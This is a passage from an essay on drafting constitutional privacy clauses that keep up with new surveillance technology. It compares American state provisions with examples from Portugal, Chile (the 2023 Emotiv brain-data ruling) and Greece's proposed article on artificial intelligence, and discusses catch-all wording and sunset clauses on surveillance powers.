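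But *Olmstead* is evidence against Kerr's view. In 1928 the Court held that the Fourth Amendment's neutral text did not cover wiretapping, and for most of the next four decades New York's specific clause gave better protection. A clause that names a technology can protect people from the day it passes, while a general clause may not do so until a court changes its interpretation.

Much of the disagreement goes away if authorisations and limits are treated separately. Officials lose a power when a law authorising surveillance goes out of date and must ask for a new one, but when a limit on surveillance goes out of date, the public loses protection and officials have no reason to mention it. Ohm's argument is therefore much stronger for statutes that permit police to use a tool than for a constitutional clause that restrains them. A drafter could follow both sides' advice by writing the prohibition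 in general terms and requiring any statute that lifts it to name the technology.

### Portugal and Chile

Portugal's constitution of 1976 was one of the first to mention computers. Article 35 forbids giving citizens a single national number, because officials could have used one to link every file on a person. The ban does not cover the linking itself, which a model can now do by matching names and addresses alone.

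Article 34 of Portugal's constitution has lasted better. It forbids public authorities to interfere with correspondence, telecommunications or "other means of communication", except as the law allows in criminal procedure. In 2015 the president asked the Constitutional Court to review a bill that would let intelligence officers see records of who had contacted whom, when and from where, if a panel of judges agreed each time. The court rejected the bill because intelligence work is not criminal procedure, even when judges approve it. Parliament tried again in 2017, and in 2019 the court again struck down access to records of people's communications, but it allowed intelligence officers some subscriber and location data in cases such as terrorism and espionage. In 2022 it also struck down a law that made phone companies keep everyone's traffic and location data for a year.

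The narrow exception was the main reason for the outcomes in the intelligence cases. The Portuguese text describes what it protects in broad terms and allows only a precisely defined exception, whereas American search clauses are precise about warrants but leave exceptions to the word "unreasonable". Portugal's president, its ombudsman or a tenth of its members of parliament can also take a law to the court, so nobody has to prove that an agency watched them. An American state couldn't gain that advantage through constitutional wording alone. The rigidity of the Portuguese text also has drawbacks, and politicians have tried to remove it. When the president dissolved parliament in January 2024, it was considering a revision that would have given the intelligence services access to metadata.

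In 2021 Chile's legislators tried to anticipate a technology by amending the constitution to require that the law protect "brain activity" and the information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, who had promoted the amendment as a senator, then bought a headset from the American company Emotiv that records electrical signals from the brain. Emotiv stored his data, and he could not export it without a paid licence. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company to delete the data and told regulators to assess the device. The judges did not accept that his agreement to the terms covered the use of his data for research.

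Chile's court ruled less than two years after the 2021 amendment, much faster than anything in Missouri. The amendment was easy to apply because the case concerned a headset that reads brain signals, exactly what the drafters had imagined. The dispute was with a company, and the judges also relied on Chile's general privacy right. The 2021 wording would help much less against software that guesses a person's mood from their face or typing, because such software would produce similar information without recording any brain activity.

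### Greece's proposed article on AI

Greek Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis proposed a constitutional amendment requiring AI to serve human society, according to a May 2026 report in Newsday. Papadopoulos (2026), in *Greek prime minister pushes for constitutional reform*, quotes him asking for a constitution "that keeps pace with our times".

In committee in June, Evripidis Stylianidis, who presented the governing party's case, called for a new article 5B and an independent authority to which people could report abuses of AI. Enikos' *Επιτροπή Αναθεώρησης Συντάγματος* (2026) reports that he did not think one clause would be enough, but wanted it to give direction to legislators, officials and courts. In *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a column on the news site iefimerida, Παλληκάρης (2026) described the debate as a quick discussion that passed almost unnoticed.

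The article is a long way from adoption. According to Simits's *New Democracy submits constitutional revision proposals to Parliament* (2026), 155 MPs signed the package, which also covers private universities and the president's term. News.gr's *Στην επόμενη Βουλή θα κριθεί η τύχη της Αναθεώρησης του Συντάγματος* (2026) reports that most provisions got between 158 and 161 votes in the first vote in July. A second vote in September had similar results. No proposal reached 180 of the 300 votes, so each needs 180 in the parliament that follows the next election, as Mareta's *Greece is revising its constitution* (2026) explains. Mareta regards the whole revision as an attempt to write the governing party's programme into the constitution.

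The new article would follow article 5A, which in 2001 gave Greeks a right to participate in the "Information Society", a phrase few people use now. The term "artificial intelligence" may last longer, but its meaning keeps changing, and a duty to serve society does not forbid any particular act. An opinion piece in To Vima argued that the text risks being symbolic unless decisions affecting rights stay explainable, reviewable and attributable to human authorities.

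The older article 9A may limit surveillance more. It protects people against the collection and use of their personal data, "especially by electronic means", and guarantees an independent authority. In 2024 that authority fined Greece's migration ministry €175,000 over two surveillance systems in migrant camps, one of which uses algorithms to raise alerts from camera footage. The fine rested on EU data-protection law, so the constitution mostly contributed an enforcer that a government can't easily abolish.

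### Ways to slow the ageing

The simplest way to cover future technology is a catch-all phrase such as Illinois's "or other means", but judges tend to interpret a catch-all by the words around it. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), a fisherman had ordered undersized grouper thrown overboard, and prosecutors charged him under a law against destroying "any record, document, or tangible object". The U.S. Supreme Court held that a fish was not a tangible object under that law. Courts could read "other information" just as narrowly when it follows a list of phones, emails and messages. A drafter can reduce the risk by putting the general term first and following it with examples, introduced by "including but not limited to". A catch-all also can't override an instruction like Florida's, which ties the clause's interpretation to federal decisions.

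A statement of purpose can help judges identify the harm a section addresses after its terms for technology go out of date. A drafter might write that the section exists to prevent government from tracking people it has no reason to suspect. But a stated purpose can narrow a right as well as extend it. Montana's judges used the concerns of 1972 to reject Staker's claim, and a sentence about tracking would help little against a model that predicts illness. A statement of purpose also forbids nothing by itself, which is the problem with Greece's draft.

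The privacy right that Hawaii's voters approved in 1978 bars infringement without a compelling state interest and says the legislature "shall take affirmative steps to implement this right". In theory, this keeps the constitution short while statutes stay current, but the duty has no deadline, and American courts very rarely order legislators to pass a law. Hawaii's legislature set up a task force on modern privacy law in 2019, 41 years after the vote, and bills for a general data-privacy statute have failed since. The state's Supreme Court did more in *State v. Walton* (2014), when it abandoned its earlier view that people lose any privacy claim over information they give a company. The illustrative clause avoids the problem of legislative delay because its ban applies until legislators act.

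All four states that adopted data amendments already have scheduled constitutional review. They are among 14 states that must periodically ask voters whether to hold a constitutional convention. New Hampshire asks every ten years, Michigan every 16, and Missouri and Montana every 20. Voters in Missouri and New Hampshire said no in 2022. A convention could rewrite the whole constitution, which deters people who want to fix only one clause.

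Florida has a commission that meets every 20 years and can send amendments straight to the ballot. In the 2017–18 round, a member proposed narrowing the state's privacy right so that it covered only information, which would have removed its protection for abortion. The proposal never reached voters, but it shows that opponents of a right can also use a scheduled review to try to weaken it.

It is safer to put expiry dates on surveillance powers than on the constitutional right that limits them. The constitution could provide that any statute authorising automated surveillance lapses after, say, six years unless legislators renew it. At each renewal, police would have to explain in public what the tool had achieved, and the law would have to describe the tool as it then worked. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act illustrates the drawback. At each deadline, Congress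 has let reformers argue their case and has then tended to renew the power, because few members want to be blamed for letting it lapse.
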